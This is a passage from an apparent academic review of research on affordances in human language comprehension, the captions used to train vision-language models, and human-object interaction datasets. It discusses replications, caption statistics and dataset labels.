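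These results suggest that people use affordances in comprehension, at least when they have time to think. The ratings were unhurried, so readers could have worked out how a newspaper might stop the wind as if solving a puzzle. Glenberg and Robertson replied that people in a separate experiment read the workable sentences as quickly as the ordinary ones. They also asked students how easily they could imagine each scene, and in the first experiment these ratings correlated with the sense ratings at 0.90 to 0.96. The correlations are consistent with readers picturing the action, but they would also occur if students were making much the same judgement twice.

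The weakest part is the measure of association. The LSA cosines were equal, but text may contain other patterns that separate newspapers from matchbooks. Burgess made a similar complaint about using such a model to represent the opposing view. A 2022 rerun with people and newer language models directly tested whether text contains such patterns. The results for people hold either way, because readers did tell the sentences apart. None of the three experiments measured movement.

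### Following instructions about visible objects

Readers who rate sentences respond after they have finished reading. To observe an interpretation as it forms, psychologists use the visual-world method, in which they give people spoken instructions about objects in front of them and record where they look. People tend to look at an object within a fraction of a second of hearing a word that could refer to it.

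In 2004, Craig Chambers, Michael Tanenhaus and James Magnuson tested whether affordances change how listeners work out the grammar of a sentence. According to Ferreira (2013), the basic result was that when people could see a liquid egg and a solid egg and were told to pour the egg, they tended to look at the liquid one as soon as they heard the verb.

The full instruction was "Pour the egg in the bowl over the flour". Until listeners heard "over the flour", "in the bowl" could specify either which egg to pour or where to pour it. One egg was in a bowl, a second egg was somewhere else, and there was also an empty bowl on the table. When both eggs were liquid, "the egg" could refer to either, so listeners needed "in the bowl" to identify the right one and mostly understood it that way. When the second egg was still in its shell, only the egg in the bowl could be poured. Listeners could then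 identify it from "the egg" alone, and they were more likely to take "in the bowl" as the destination and look at the empty bowl.

In this second situation, knowing what could be poured led people into a mistake. The words were identical in both situations, but they differed in whether another egg on the table could be poured. This suggests that listeners were using what they knew about eggs before they had settled the grammar.

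Still, the verb alone might have drawn attention to the liquid egg, since "pour" and "liquid" often occur together in text. A second experiment by the same researchers makes this less likely, because it used the verb "put", which goes with almost anything, and varied the tool in the listener's hand. A listener with a hook could pick up only objects that the hook could catch on. This narrowed the candidates and changed the reading of the ambiguous phrase in the same way, although the instruction didn't mention a hook.

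In 2002, Chambers, Tanenhaus and colleagues reported a related result with containers. They asked people to put an object inside "the can" when there were cans of several sizes in view. "The" implies that there is only one, and listeners had less trouble when only one can was big enough for the object. They seemed not to consider the small cans at all. This closely resembles the kettle request, except that the unsuitable containers are too small rather than overturned or holding pencils.

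These studies show that people quickly use affordances to understand language in the kind of setting where situated meaning matters most. But the listeners were about to carry out the instruction with their own hands, so some of the recorded eye movements may have been preparation for reaching. A person reading about eggs in a novel does not need to choose one to pick up, and may not care whether it is liquid. The results also do not require motor simulation, since a listener could rule out the egg in its shell by knowing that shells keep eggs from pouring.

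### Does a sentence leave a picture behind?

An object's position often determines what someone can do with it, so a reader who tracks affordances might also track position. Robert Stanfield and Rolf Zwaan tested a related idea in 2001, in *The effect of implied orientation derived from verbal context on picture recognition*. People read a sentence about, for example, hammering a nail into a wall or into a floor, then saw a picture of a nail and said whether the sentence had mentioned that object. The sentence never stated the nail's direction, and the direction didn't affect the right answer. People still answered a few hundredths of a second faster when the pictured nail pointed the way the sentence implied.

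Stanfield and Zwaan concluded that readers mentally simulate what a sentence describes, including details it only implies. Similar experiments found the same kind of advantage for shape. After a sentence about an eagle in the sky, people were quicker to recognise a picture of an eagle with its wings spread than one with its wings folded, and the reverse held after a sentence about an eagle in a nest.

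The result for shape has held up better than the original one for orientation. When Zwaan and Diane Pecher repeated the experiments online in 2012, they found a clear advantage for shape and only a small one for orientation. Sau-Chin Chen and colleagues then ran a much larger test of orientation, with nearly 4,000 people in 18 languages, and found no compelling evidence of any advantage, so most people who read about a nail in a wall may well not picture the nail as horizontal.

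Even a reliable effect would be weak evidence about affordances. It would suggest that readers represent how an object looks, but someone can picture a horizontal nail without thinking about what they could do with it. The simulation in question is also visual, so it would not involve the motor system. The null result for orientation matters for theories built on habitats because it suggests that people may not work out an object's position until they need it. For example, a listener asked to fill a cup needs to know which way up it is, while a reader can confirm that a sentence mentioned a cup without knowing this. Researchers have since given the picture-matching task to models.

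### Does seeing a handle prepare the hand?

The evidence for motor simulation begins with experiments that used pictures instead of sentences. In 1998 Mike Tucker and Rob Ellis showed people photographs of household objects, such as pans and jugs, with the handle on the left or the right. People pressed a key with one hand if the object was upright and with the other if it was upside down. The handle was irrelevant to the task, yet people responded faster when it was on the same side as the hand they had to use. Tucker and Ellis took this to mean that seeing an object partly prepares the hand to grasp it.

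The advantage may instead come from attention. People respond faster on the left to almost anything that stands out on the left, whether or not they could pick it up, and a handle draws attention to its side. If seeing the handle prepared a grasp, the advantage should be specific to the hand that would do the grasping. But in 2002 John Phillips and Robert Ward found the same advantage when people responded with foot pedals, and in 2010 Dongbin Cho and Robert Proctor found it when people responded with two fingers of the same hand. Other researchers still defend a role for grasping, and the size of the effect varies with the task and the pictures. At best, the effect shows that seeing a graspable object can prepare a movement. Under either explanation, it tells us little about how people understand the word "pan".

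Feng and colleagues looked for signs of affordances in the brain more directly, by scanning 12 people as they judged whether they could grasp, kick, sit on or lift a bottle, a football, a bed and a piano. Two visual areas responded differently when the action suited the object, though only for the bottle and the football. The primary motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles, showed no such difference, so the study doesn't support the view that judging an affordance involves rehearsing the action. As a reviewer pointed out, though, results from 12 people and four objects are pilot data. The group is too small to rely on the absence of an effect as evidence against that view.

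### Sentences and the direction of a movement

The best-known evidence connecting sentences to movement is the action-sentence compatibility effect, which Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported in 2002. People read sentences that described something moving towards them ("Art handed you the pen") or away from them ("You handed Art the pen"). They indicated that a sentence made sense by moving a hand from a middle button to one nearer the body or one farther away. They started sooner when the hand movement matched the direction in the sentence. In the first experiment, with 35 people, the effect was 155 milliseconds, about 9 per cent of the average response time of 1,766 milliseconds. Glenberg and Kaschak proposed that understanding the sentence had already begun to prepare a movement in the same direction.

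Several groups later reported similar effects. Megan Papesh then ran nine experiments that should have produced the effect, but eight of them did not. Other researchers knew of unpublished failures. *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021) reports a joint test in 18 laboratories, organised to resolve the question, which did not reproduce the effect. Glenberg and Kaschak, who first reported the effect, helped to design the test.

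The labs recruited 1,492 students and analysed data from 1,278 of them, after dropping left-handers, people who made too many errors, and people whose English was not good enough. Each student listened to 80 sentences while holding down a key. Half the sentences made sense and half were jumbled, such as "Art the pen handed you". If a sentence made sense, the student let go of the key and pressed one nearer to the body or farther away, depending on the colour of a square on the screen. The main measure was how long the student took to let go.

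Before collecting data, the researchers had publicly committed to how they would interpret the result. An effect of less than 50 milliseconds would be negligible, and only one above 100 would match the earlier studies. The average times for the 903 native English speakers, in milliseconds, were as follows:

| | Hand moves towards the body | Hand moves away |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence describes motion towards the reader | 1,928 | 1,929 |
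| Sentence describes motion away | 1,941 | 1,942 |

If understanding the sentence had sped up a matching movement, the top-left and bottom-right times would be shorter than the other two. The matching times (1,928 and 1,942) average 1,935, and so do the mismatched times (1,929 and 1,941). The more careful statistical analysis put the effect between about −0.5% and +0.5%. The six labs that tested non-native speakers also found no effect, and none of the 18 labs found a significant one.

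Morey and colleagues were cautious about generalising from their failure to find the effect, because they had tested one version of the task, chosen partly because it was easy to run in many places. In that version, people listened to sentences and a coloured square showed them where to move. The failure does not bear directly on experiments in which people twist a hand or hold it in a particular shape. It also does not affect the evidence from brain scans, although Mahon and Caramazza's argument that motor activity is a by-product applies to that evidence. *On the nature of action-sentence compatibility effects* (2024) casts more doubt on simulation, because its further experiments again found no robust effects and its analysis suggests that some of the earlier successes can be explained without simulation.

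Even if the effect had replicated, it would have been limited evidence, because it would have shown only that the motor system is active while people understand certain sentences. Showing that understanding depends on this activity requires studying people who lack that activity.

### People who have never had hands

In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016), Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested whether recognising an action requires simulating it. Their participants were born without arms or with severely shortened ones. They had never made most of the hand movements that other people make, so they could not simulate them in the usual way. If recognition required simulation, they should have had trouble recognising actions such as grasping and throwing.

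In eight experiments, Vannuscorps and Caramazza found that people without ordinary arms recognised, understood and remembered hand actions, and predicted how they would continue, as efficiently as people with ordinary arms, though there was some individual variation. Both groups also made the same error. When people watch a moving arm, they tend to judge it to be slightly further along its path than it is, except when that position would be awkward for a human joint. Researchers had treated this pattern as a sign that viewers were simulating the movement with their own bodies, but it also appeared in these participants, who had no such arms to simulate with.

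Most of this work was about seeing actions, and understanding a sentence about an action might be different. In a single-case study that comes closer to language, Vannuscorps, Michael Andres and Agnesa Pillon found that a man born without arms could identify everyday hand-held objects as well as other people could, including objects he had little or no experience of using.

Supporters of simulation can reply in two ways, but both weaken the original claim. First, many people without hands use their feet with great skill, and they might understand a hand picking up a cup by simulating a foot doing it. In that case, the simulation does not have to match the action. Second, people with hands may normally rely on motor simulation, while people without them have learned another way to understand actions. If that way works just as well, motor simulation is not required. A small number of people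 is enough to make this point, because a claim about what understanding requires fails if anyone understands normally without it. Such a small group cannot show how often other people simulate actions, though.

People born without hands must have learned what hands can do largely by watching other people and talking with them. This gives some support to the idea that a model could learn affordances from images and text. The comparison is limited, though, because these people have also lived among the objects, can push and carry many of them in their own way, and have watched actions from beginning to end. A photograph of a hand on a jug handle doesn't show how the hand got there or whether the jug was full.

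## What image captions say about object use

A photograph may show a hand on a jug, and a caption could add that someone has just filled the jug at a tap. Captions also connect a vision-language model's words to its pictures, so what people leave out of captions may limit what the model learns about using objects. Most of the evidence comes from counting words in large caption collections, and these counts are harder to interpret than they look.

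### Why people leave out the obvious

Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme described reporting bias in 2013. The phrase "people murder" is more common in text than "people breathe", because everyone breathes and so people rarely write it down. A program that inferred how often things happen from how often text mentions them would conclude that people murder more often than they breathe.

In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice argued that speakers follow a few unspoken maxims and expect others to do the same: give as much information as the listener needs and no more (Quantity), say only what you have evidence for (Quality), keep to the point (Relevance), and be clear (Manner). In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Amita Kamath and colleagues apply these maxims to captions. Someone captioning a photograph of a boy throwing a ball will not add that the ball is going to fall, because readers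 already know that and the writer hasn't seen it happen.

The caption "person driving a car" leaves out the driver's hands on the steering wheel for the same reason. Mentioning them would suggest something unusual about them. Henlein and colleagues point out that a picture of someone driving should have something in common with pictures of people holding tools, but the caption gives a model no indication of the connection.

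Grice's reasoning also suggests which affordances captions will omit. "A woman drinking from a cup" names the cup's telic affordance. Readers can infer that she is holding the cup (the Gibsonian affordance) and that it isn't upside down (the habitat), so the writer has little reason to mention either. If the cup is on a shelf, the caption probably won't mention drinking either.

Unusual facts, however, are worth reporting. Kamath and colleagues note that "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana". By the same logic, a caption writer is much more likely to mention a driver's steering if the driver steers with their knees. Captions may therefore give a distorted as well as incomplete picture of how people use things.

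### How many actions a caption names

COCO is a widely used collection of everyday photographs with captions written by paid workers. Ronchi and Perona (2015), in *Describing Common Human Visual Actions in Images*, compared its captions with a much fuller record of what the people in the photographs were doing. They listed 140 actions that a child of six to eight could easily tell apart by sight. Annotators marked everything and everyone that each person was interacting with, and chose all the actions that applied. Images had 11.1 actions on average, counting only the labels that at least two of three annotators chose, whereas a caption typically focuses on one.

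The gap is probably smaller for object use. More than half of the interactions were with other people, and the most common label was "be with", which annotators used for people in the same group. COCO also has several captions for each photograph, and they don't all describe the same action. For one street scene, different captions mention a man reading a paper, a man looking at his phone, and a police officer riding a motorised two-wheeler.

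Ronchi and Perona found 2,321 different verbs in the captions, but only 66 occurred more than 500 times. The photographs are limited too, since the labels Ronchi and Perona added themselves covered only about 20 to 30 actions well enough for thorough study.

Some of the omissions come from COCO's instructions rather than the writers' habits. Workers were told to describe visible things and not what might have happened before or afterwards. For *HL Dataset*, Cafagna, van Deemter and Gatt (2023) asked new workers where each of 14,997 COCO photographs showing people was taken, what the person was doing, and why. One original caption describes a woman and a boy sitting in the snow outside a cabin. A new worker answered that they were relaxing after skiing, and the reason given was that they wanted to have a good time together.

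Other people rated the likelihood of these interpretations at 4.47 out of 5 on average. Photographs can therefore suggest goals that ordinary captions leave out, and goals help determine which affordance matters. But the workers explained what people were already doing and were not asked what else someone could do with the objects.

Web captions vary more, because people write them for their own purposes. In *Clue*, Alikhani, Sharma and colleagues (2020) had two linguistics students label 10,000 captions by how they related to their images. About 16 per cent described an extended action and accompanied a photograph of one moment in it. That figure covers both human and machine writing, since half of the captions were by people, from a web collection called Conceptual Captions, and half were by captioning models. It is also not a count of affordances, because it includes actions such as a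 boy swimming in a lake and excludes uses that nobody is carrying out, such as an empty chair "for reading". Another category, for captions that told a story or gave background, included some that read like instructions.

Filtering can remove captions that describe how an object is used. According to Cafagna and colleagues, Conceptual Captions excludes captions that don't mention any object a computer vision model detected in the image. "Keeps you dry on the way to work", under a photograph of an umbrella, would be excluded because it names no object.

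### Comparing captions with instructions

The most direct study of affordance language in captions is by Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*. They had found that VLMs differed from humans more when describing what people could do in a scene than when describing most other things, and they wanted to know whether training captions might be responsible.

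They examined Conceptual 12M, which has 12 million image-text pairs from the web, and RedCaps, which has another 12 million from Reddit. For comparison they used articles from WikiHow, a website of practical instructions. They compiled 150 words connected with affordances, covering permission and constraint ("allow", "caution"), tools and their use ("use", "enable"), and access ("narrow", "path"). They then selected 40 of these to match 40 emotion words in frequency in general English. They used emotion words as a control because VLMs had done better at describing feelings.

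Emotion words made up 52 per cent of the matched words found in Conceptual 12M, 56 per cent in RedCaps and 36 per cent in WikiHow. Affordance words therefore had a larger share in WikiHow's how-to text. In the captions, however, the two kinds were close to equal, and Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that such a modest imbalance was unlikely to explain the models' difficulty. The percentages don't show how common either kind of word was overall, since a collection with very few of both could produce the same split.

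They then looked at grammar, since "the path" and "you can walk along the path" both contain "path" but only the second describes a use for it. A program parsed the sentences containing a word from either list and checked for six features. The table shows the difference in percentage points between WikiHow and each caption collection. Positive numbers mean the feature was more common in WikiHow.

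| Feature | WikiHow minus Conceptual 12M | Cramér's V | WikiHow minus RedCaps | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You" or "your" in the sentence | 90.4 | 0.88 | 93.2 | 0.93 |
| Imperative sentence | 12.9 | 0.18 | 1.1 | 0.01 |
| Listed word used as a verb | 11.7 | 0.11 | −6.3 | 0.06 |
| Purpose clause ("to open") | 5.8 | 0.11 | 4.2 | 0.08 |
| Modal verb ("can sit") | 3.3 | 0.11 | 2.8 | 0.09 |
| Spatial phrase ("through the door") | −3.5 | 0.04 | −9.1 | 0.10 |

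Cramér's V measures how strongly a feature is associated with one collection rather than the other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). With two collections and a feature that is either present or absent,

V = √(χ² / n)

where χ² measures how far the counts depart from what one would expect if the feature were equally common in both, and n is the number of cases. The published values imply that n was more than a million for each comparison. With so many cases, even the imperative difference for RedCaps, with a V of 0.01, was statistically significant, so the size of V matters much more than the significance test.

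Only "you" stands out by that standard. Spatial phrases were slightly more common in captions than in WikiHow, and the listed words appeared as verbs more often in the Reddit captions than in the instructions. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that captions describe spatial relations but rarely connect them to someone being told how to act. They suggested that training on text addressed to a reader might help.

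WikiHow addresses its readers whatever the subject, which weakens this inference. An article on coping with grief will often use "you", and "a man opens a jar with a spoon" describes an affordance without the word. A fairer comparison would use third-person descriptions of people using things, such as accounts of craftsmen at work. If captions still contained fewer affordances, genre would be less likely to explain the difference.

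The 93-point gap means that at least 93 per cent of the WikiHow cases contained "you" or "your". That is surprisingly high for single sentences, since instructions such as "Rinse the cup" contain neither word. The program may have treated longer stretches of WikiHow as single sentences. If one sentence in three contained "you", about 98 per cent of ten-sentence passages would contain it, and comparing such passages with short captions would partly measure length.

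Searching captions with a word list can miss relevant captions and return irrelevant ones. A list built around permission, tools and access could easily miss "woman drinking coffee", which describes a telic affordance in ordinary words. When Kamath and colleagues searched LAION, a web collection of about two billion image-text pairs, for spatial language, they got irrelevant phrases such as "jeans under $25". After checking samples by hand, they cut their estimate for spatial language from 0.3 to 0.1 per cent, and for counting from 8.8 to 1.7 per cent.

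Rosenberg and colleagues regard the corpus evidence as correlational and do not think sparse caption data alone explains the models' deficit. Their analysis shows that captions rarely address a reader, but it is still uncertain how much captions reveal about affordances.

### Does more data help?

Even 0.1 per cent of two billion captions is two million, so rare information might be plentiful in a large enough collection. Kamath and colleagues tested this for spatial relations, counting, negation and time, but not for affordances. They compared 32 versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. The versions varied in model size, length of training and number of training pairs, which ranged from 80 million to two billion.

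Scaling up helped with counting, which captions represented best of the four skills. It barely helped with negation and did not help with spatial relations or time. Models of five different sizes chose the right spatial description only 26 to 31 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 25. Adding captions translated from other languages did not help either, so the omissions are not peculiar to English speakers.

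These results show a limit of ordinary captions, not of VLMs in general. Qwen2-VL, a 2024 model with a different design and training data, got 98 per cent on spatial relations in the same tests. Affordances may also be easier to learn from captions than "left of". A model can hardly learn which side counts as left unless captions use the word, but captions often name at least one thing that someone in the picture is doing with an object.

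Changing the instructions had a much larger effect than adding captions of the usual kind. Kamath and colleagues asked people to caption the same 100 COCO photographs under four sets of instructions. Two sets came from LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo, which are sources of VLM training data, and asked for the number and position of objects. Another set, which the researchers wrote themselves, asked for all four kinds of information.

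| Information in the caption | COCO instructions | LLaVA-1.5 instructions | PixMo instructions | Kamath and colleagues' instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counting | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

Each number is a count out of 100 captions. People could express negation and time when asked, so they had been leaving them out by choice. But asking about one kind of information did little to increase mentions of the others. By analogy, asking for more detail might not produce many mentions of affordances unless the request specifically asked what people could do with the objects.

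### Longer captions and captions written by models

Developers increasingly train VLMs on detailed captions, many of them written by other models. Length alone gives mixed results, because people asked for longer captions wrote more of what they were already inclined to mention. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the COCO instructions with a 50-word minimum, spatial relations and counting appeared about twice as often, but none of the 50 captions contained negation or time.

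Verb counts show a similar pattern. For *ImageInWords*, Garg, Burns and colleagues (2024) had people correct and expand a model's drafts to produce 9,018 very detailed image descriptions. These average 217 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) and 19.1 verbs, compared with 41 tokens and 3.5 verbs in an earlier collection, Localized Narratives. But they contain 8.8 verbs per 100 tokens, barely more than the 8.5 in Localized Narratives. The rate is about 7 in the three other collections they list.

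Many of the extra verbs have little to do with use. In one description of a fountain in Vienna, the basin "takes up" part of the scene, the rim "alternates" between flat and flowing sections, and the stem "rises" to the next level. But the description also mentions three people sitting on the rim and basin walls that "rise to a sitting height". This is very close to Gibson's account of a seat, and a short caption would almost certainly omit it. The instructions to annotators may have helped, since they listed function among the features to describe and drew attention to people's interactions with objects.

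Captions written entirely by models are cheaper but reproduce the habits of human writers. LLaVA-1.5's training data includes text by GPT-4, which was instructed to cover counts and positions. Kamath and colleagues found many wrong counts and spatial terms in the data, such as "left of" for something on the right. Model captions can also be more plainly descriptive than human ones. In the sample that Alikhani and colleagues labelled, captions by 2019 models contained less storytelling and background than human captions, and about 17 per cent were irrelevant to the image, compared with 3 per cent of human captions. Current models write much better captions, but an error about how an object is used could be harder to spot than an irrelevant caption.

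A language model could also fill the gap by adding, from what it learned in text, that a pictured cup is for drinking from. A VLM trained on these captions would learn to associate drinking with pictures of cups. But if the language model added the same sentence for every cup, including one full of pencils, the sentence would give no information about what a particular cup affords.

### When the picture shows what the caption omits

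The driver's hands may be plainly visible even though no word refers to them. Whether a model learns from them depends on how it is trained and on what else the captions mention. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, worked this out for an idealised form of contrastive training. Suppose that a picture x has a set of properties s, and that captions correctly state only some of them, s_stated. At the optimum, the image encoder f satisfies

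f(x) = h(s_stated)

for some function h, so the embedding depends only on the stated properties. If no caption distinguishes upright cups from overturned ones, an image embedding that did so would match its caption less well, and training would discourage it. More pairs of the same kind do not change this result.

In simulations, Cai and colleagues recovered the stated properties from the embeddings almost perfectly and the omitted ones hardly at all, as long as the properties were independent. When an omitted property was correlated with a stated one, they partly recovered it too.

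The exception covers some facts about object use. Hands on a steering wheel regularly accompany driving, so an encoder could use them to recognise driving even if captions about driving never mention hands. A cup's orientation is also partly predictable when the caption mentions drinking. But a cup described only as "on a table" may be either way up, and such captions do little to train an encoder to record which. On this account, the most harmful omissions are facts that vary independently of anything the caption mentions. These are often the facts needed to tell how an object can be used, such as whether a cup is upright and can be filled.

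The theory covers properties that captions never state or often get wrong, but real captions occasionally mention almost any property. It also concerns contrastive training, and a VLM may learn more from later training on questions and answers. An experiment in *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) still broadly supports the theory. Using a fixed set of artificial images, it found that the models' bias towards objects over attributes shrank as the captions listed more attributes.

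Conversely, a model does not necessarily learn a word because it appears in captions. *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding* (Hendricks and Nematzadeh, 2021) tested models trained mostly on Conceptual Captions, using pairs such as a girl lying on grass and a girl sitting on grass. The models did worse on verbs than on subjects or objects, and the frequency of the test examples in the training data did not explain the difference. A model trained on COCO, a smaller collection with more accurate captions, did better. These models are old, but the result is a reason not to treat word counts as a measure of what a model has learned.

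Word counts also do not measure what the pictures contain. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reports that separate searches of captions and images for 4,029 concepts often found a concept in one but not the other. The concepts were mostly things rather than actions. For affordances, the equivalent check requires someone to look at the photographs and record what people are doing with the objects.

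## Datasets that label people using objects

In human-object interaction (HOI) datasets, paid annotators mark the people and objects in photographs and choose verbs for what the people are doing. These datasets have at most a few hundred thousand images, while web collections have billions, so they are more useful as a sample of what photographs show, including things a caption might not mention, than as training data for VLMs.

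### What a label records that a caption omits

*HICO* (Chao, Wang and colleagues, 2015) is a dataset of 47,774 photographs for which annotators answered a separate question about each verb on a fixed list. A photograph of a cyclist therefore gets a yes or no for riding, holding, straddling, repairing, washing and several other actions. A "no" for holding means that the rider's hands are off the bike. Someone captioning the same photograph would probably write only "riding a bike", and may have left out holding because they didn't bother to mention it.

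In HICO, 1,460 photographs show someone riding a bicycle and 1,392 show someone holding one. TUHOI, an earlier dataset whose annotators described actions in their own words, has 272 entries for "ride" with bicycles and only 21 for "hold". The comparison is rough because the two datasets use different photographs, but these counts are what one would expect if people leave out the Gibsonian affordance (holding) when they can name the telic one (riding).

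Fixed lists don't remove reporting bias completely. Chao and colleagues took their verbs from COCO captions and from a Google collection of word combinations, so an action that people rarely write about may be missing from the list. They found the photographs by searching Flickr for phrases such as "fix bike", so the sample also depends on the words attached to pictures. Even after a second search aimed at rare actions, only six photographs showed anyone washing a bicycle.

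### How four datasets encode an action

HICO's labels identify the actions in a photograph but not their locations. *Learning to Detect Human-Object Interactions* (Chao, Liu and colleagues, 2017) added the locations and called the result HICO-DET. Given the sentence "A person riding a bicycle", an annotator draws a box around each rider and each bicycle with a rider, then links each rider to their bicycle. Each interaction is a linked pair of boxes with one of 600 labels, such as "drink with cup". HICO-DET has 151,276 of these pairs in 47,776 images.

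*Visual Semantic Role Labeling* (Gupta and Malik, 2015) introduced V-COCO, a dataset that distinguishes the object a person acts on from the instrument they use. When someone cuts a cake with a knife, the cake is the object and the knife is the instrument. V-COCO covers only 26 actions. Gupta and Malik dropped "pick", "place", "give" and "take" because it was unclear from a single photograph which was happening.

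Yatskar, Zettlemoyer and Farhadi (2016), in *Situation Recognition*, went further with imSitu, a dataset in which each verb has its own set of roles. For a photograph of a man clipping a sheep, the roles cover the man, his shears, the wool, the sheep it comes from and the field. The dataset has 504 verbs and 126,102 images, according to *About imSitu*, a page by AI2, the research institute that hosts it.

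*Visual Genome* (Krishna, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) has no fixed list of verbs. Workers wrote about 42 short descriptions of different parts of each image and turned them into relationships such as riding(man, horse). The most common relationship is "on". Krishna and colleagues suggest reading affordances from these relationships by listing everything that people ride, which includes horses, bicycles, elephants and skateboards. But the workers chose what to describe, so a relationship can be missing from the records even if the image shows it, just as a caption can leave out something in the image.

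None of the four datasets has a dedicated field for an object's habitat, so the label "drink with cup" doesn't record whether the cup is upright. Visual Genome's workers could add attributes such as "empty", but only if they thought to. *An Abstract Specification of VoxML as an Annotation Language* (Lee, Krishnaswamy and Pustejovsky, 2023) proposes a format for annotating sentences about visible interactions that would include habitats.

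### Which verbs go with which objects

Researchers can also ask people directly what is possible, without showing them a photograph. Chao, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Mining Semantic Affordances of Visual Object Categories*, combined 20 kinds of object with 957 verb meanings and asked five people about each pair. The question was whether a human could perform the action on the object. These are some of their examples, including a few objects from outside the original 20:

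| Action | Object | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Car | Definitely yes |
| Turn around | Sofa | Yes |
| Squeeze | Bottle | Maybe |
| Repair | Wineglass | Maybe |
| Capture | Chair | No |
| Set fire to | Knife | No |
| Wear | Airplane | Definitely no |

People judged about 24 per cent of the pairs possible, which required an average answer of at least "normally yes". The "maybe" for squeezing a bottle shows a weakness of asking about kinds of object, since plastic bottles give way and glass ones don't. Some answers are also odd, such as the "definitely yes" for "feed" with "dog", because the form defined "feed" as an animal taking in food, which a person doesn't do to a dog.

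Chao and colleagues then tested whether a program could predict these judgements. For each object, the program ranked the actions from most to least plausible. The researchers scored each ranking by its average precision:

AP = (1/R) Σ P(k)

Here R is the number of correct actions, P(k) is the share of the first k actions that are correct, and the sum covers each position k that holds a correct action. If there are two correct actions and the program ranks them first and third, the precisions are 1 and 2/3, so the AP is 0.83. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average AP over all classes, which in this case are the 20 objects. Researchers often multiply it by 100.

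| Method | mAP |
|---|---|
| Random order | 25.2 |
| Similarity of word vectors (LSA or Word2Vec) | 28.5 |
| Images from a search engine | 29.7 |
| How often the verb and noun occur together in text | 40.7 |
| Human ratings of the other 19 objects | 63.7 |

The image method performed poorly, but it hardly tested what photographs contain. The program searched Google Images for a phrase such as "wash bicycle" and measured how easily a classifier could tell the results from random pictures, assuming that a real action would produce similar-looking results. "Wear bicycle" scored 90 per cent because its results looked alike for unrelated reasons, while "wash bicycle" scored 63.5 per cent.

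The best method was collaborative filtering, which online services use to predict how someone will rate a film based on other people's ratings. Given what people can do with cars and buses, it can predict fairly well what they can do with trains. Unlike the simple text and image methods, it also learned from human ratings.

Later work extracted more information from text. Lam, Pereira and colleagues, in *Mental representations of objects reflect the ways in which we interact*, searched about three billion words of web pages and Wikipedia for sentences in which someone does something to an object, and grouped verbs that apply to similar objects. They tested the resulting rankings on an extended version of the ratings by Chao and colleagues. The actions that people called definitely possible were, on average, 23 per cent of the way down the list, compared with 50 per cent for a random order.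 Text therefore contains much information about which verbs suit which kinds of object, but these rankings leave out habitats.

### Why an observed interaction is not an affordance

HICO-DET has 117 verbs and 80 objects, which make 9,360 combinations. Hou, Yu and Tao (2022) point out in *Discovering Human-Object Interaction Concepts via Self-Compositional Learning* that it has labels for only 600 of them, and that 80 of those labels mean "no interaction". Their examples of reasonable combinations without a label include filling a bowl, which a person with a kettle might need to do if their cup is full of pencils, and riding a zebra.

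Photographs can show only uses that someone has performed, and many of those are rare. *Commonly Uncommon* (Yatskar, Ordonez and colleagues, 2017) measured how often the combinations in imSitu's evaluation images appear in its training images. Combinations with fewer than ten training examples accounted for 35 per cent of the predictions a model had to make.

It is also unclear what a program should conclude when a verb and noun never occur together. *Disentangled Action Recognition with Knowledge Bases* (2022) assumes that such a combination may be unobserved rather than impossible. A program that treats every missing combination as impossible would learn, for example, that nobody can fill a bowl. But if it ignores missing combinations, it gets no examples of impossible actions, and Hou and colleagues warn that such a program tends to become confident about impossible combinations too.

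Other labels record actions that reveal little about the object. V-COCO has 7,609 examples of people holding something and 7,172 of people looking at something, but only 215 of drinking. People can look at almost anything, so "look" hardly distinguishes one object from another. On Gibson's definition, an object affords whatever a person manages to do with it, so a photograph of someone sitting on a suitcase shows an affordance. But incidental contact, such as an elbow touching a table, reveals very little about what the object is for.

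### Telling purpose from structure

Henlein and colleagues tested whether a model could distinguish using an object for its purpose (telic) from handling it in other ways (Gibsonian). They gave each of HICO-DET's 600 object-verb pairs one of these two labels, so riding a bicycle is telic and holding one is Gibsonian. They then adapted an existing human-object interaction model to predict these labels instead of verbs, and trained the new model, AffordanceUPT, on 33,593 images.

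The usual HICO-DET test is stricter than ranking a list of verbs because the model must also locate the person and the object. A prediction counts as correct only if the label is right and, for both the person and the object, the area shared by the predicted box and the annotator's box is more than half the total area the two boxes cover.

AffordanceUPT's mAP was 27.58 on the standard split, within about five points of ordinary HOI models on the same dataset. This score reflects more than how often the model confused the two kinds of affordance. Henlein and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the boxes, since annotators had often drawn several different ones around the same person. The model was also penalized for finding affordances that the annotators had not labelled.

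A model could do well on the standard split by recognising "ride" and "bicycle" and remembering which label that pair had in training. Henlein and colleagues therefore retrained it without certain objects or verbs and tested it on images containing them:

| Withheld from training | mAP when withheld | mAP of the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 35.74 | 46.69 |
| Car | 20.44 | 33.54 |
| Wield | 32.99 | 37.23 |
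| Drive | 21.40 | 26.05 |
| Book and read | 24.11 | 31.46 |
| Car and drive | 15.63 | 22.63 |

Withholding both "car" and "drive" cut the score from 22.63 to 15.63, but the model could still identify some telic uses of cars. It could not have memorised the label for driving a car, so it must have used something that cars share with other objects, such as the position of a person inside a vehicle. The scores are not quite comparable, because the retrained models were tested on images from both halves of the dataset and the standard model only on the usual test half. Cars were also not completely new to the system, because its object detector, which Henlein and colleagues did not retrain, could already find them.

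In a plot of the model's representations of person-object pairs, where similar pairs appeared close together, bottles and cups overlapped. Bicycles and horses were near each other when people were using them for their purpose, but horses that people were handling in other ways were nearer to dogs.

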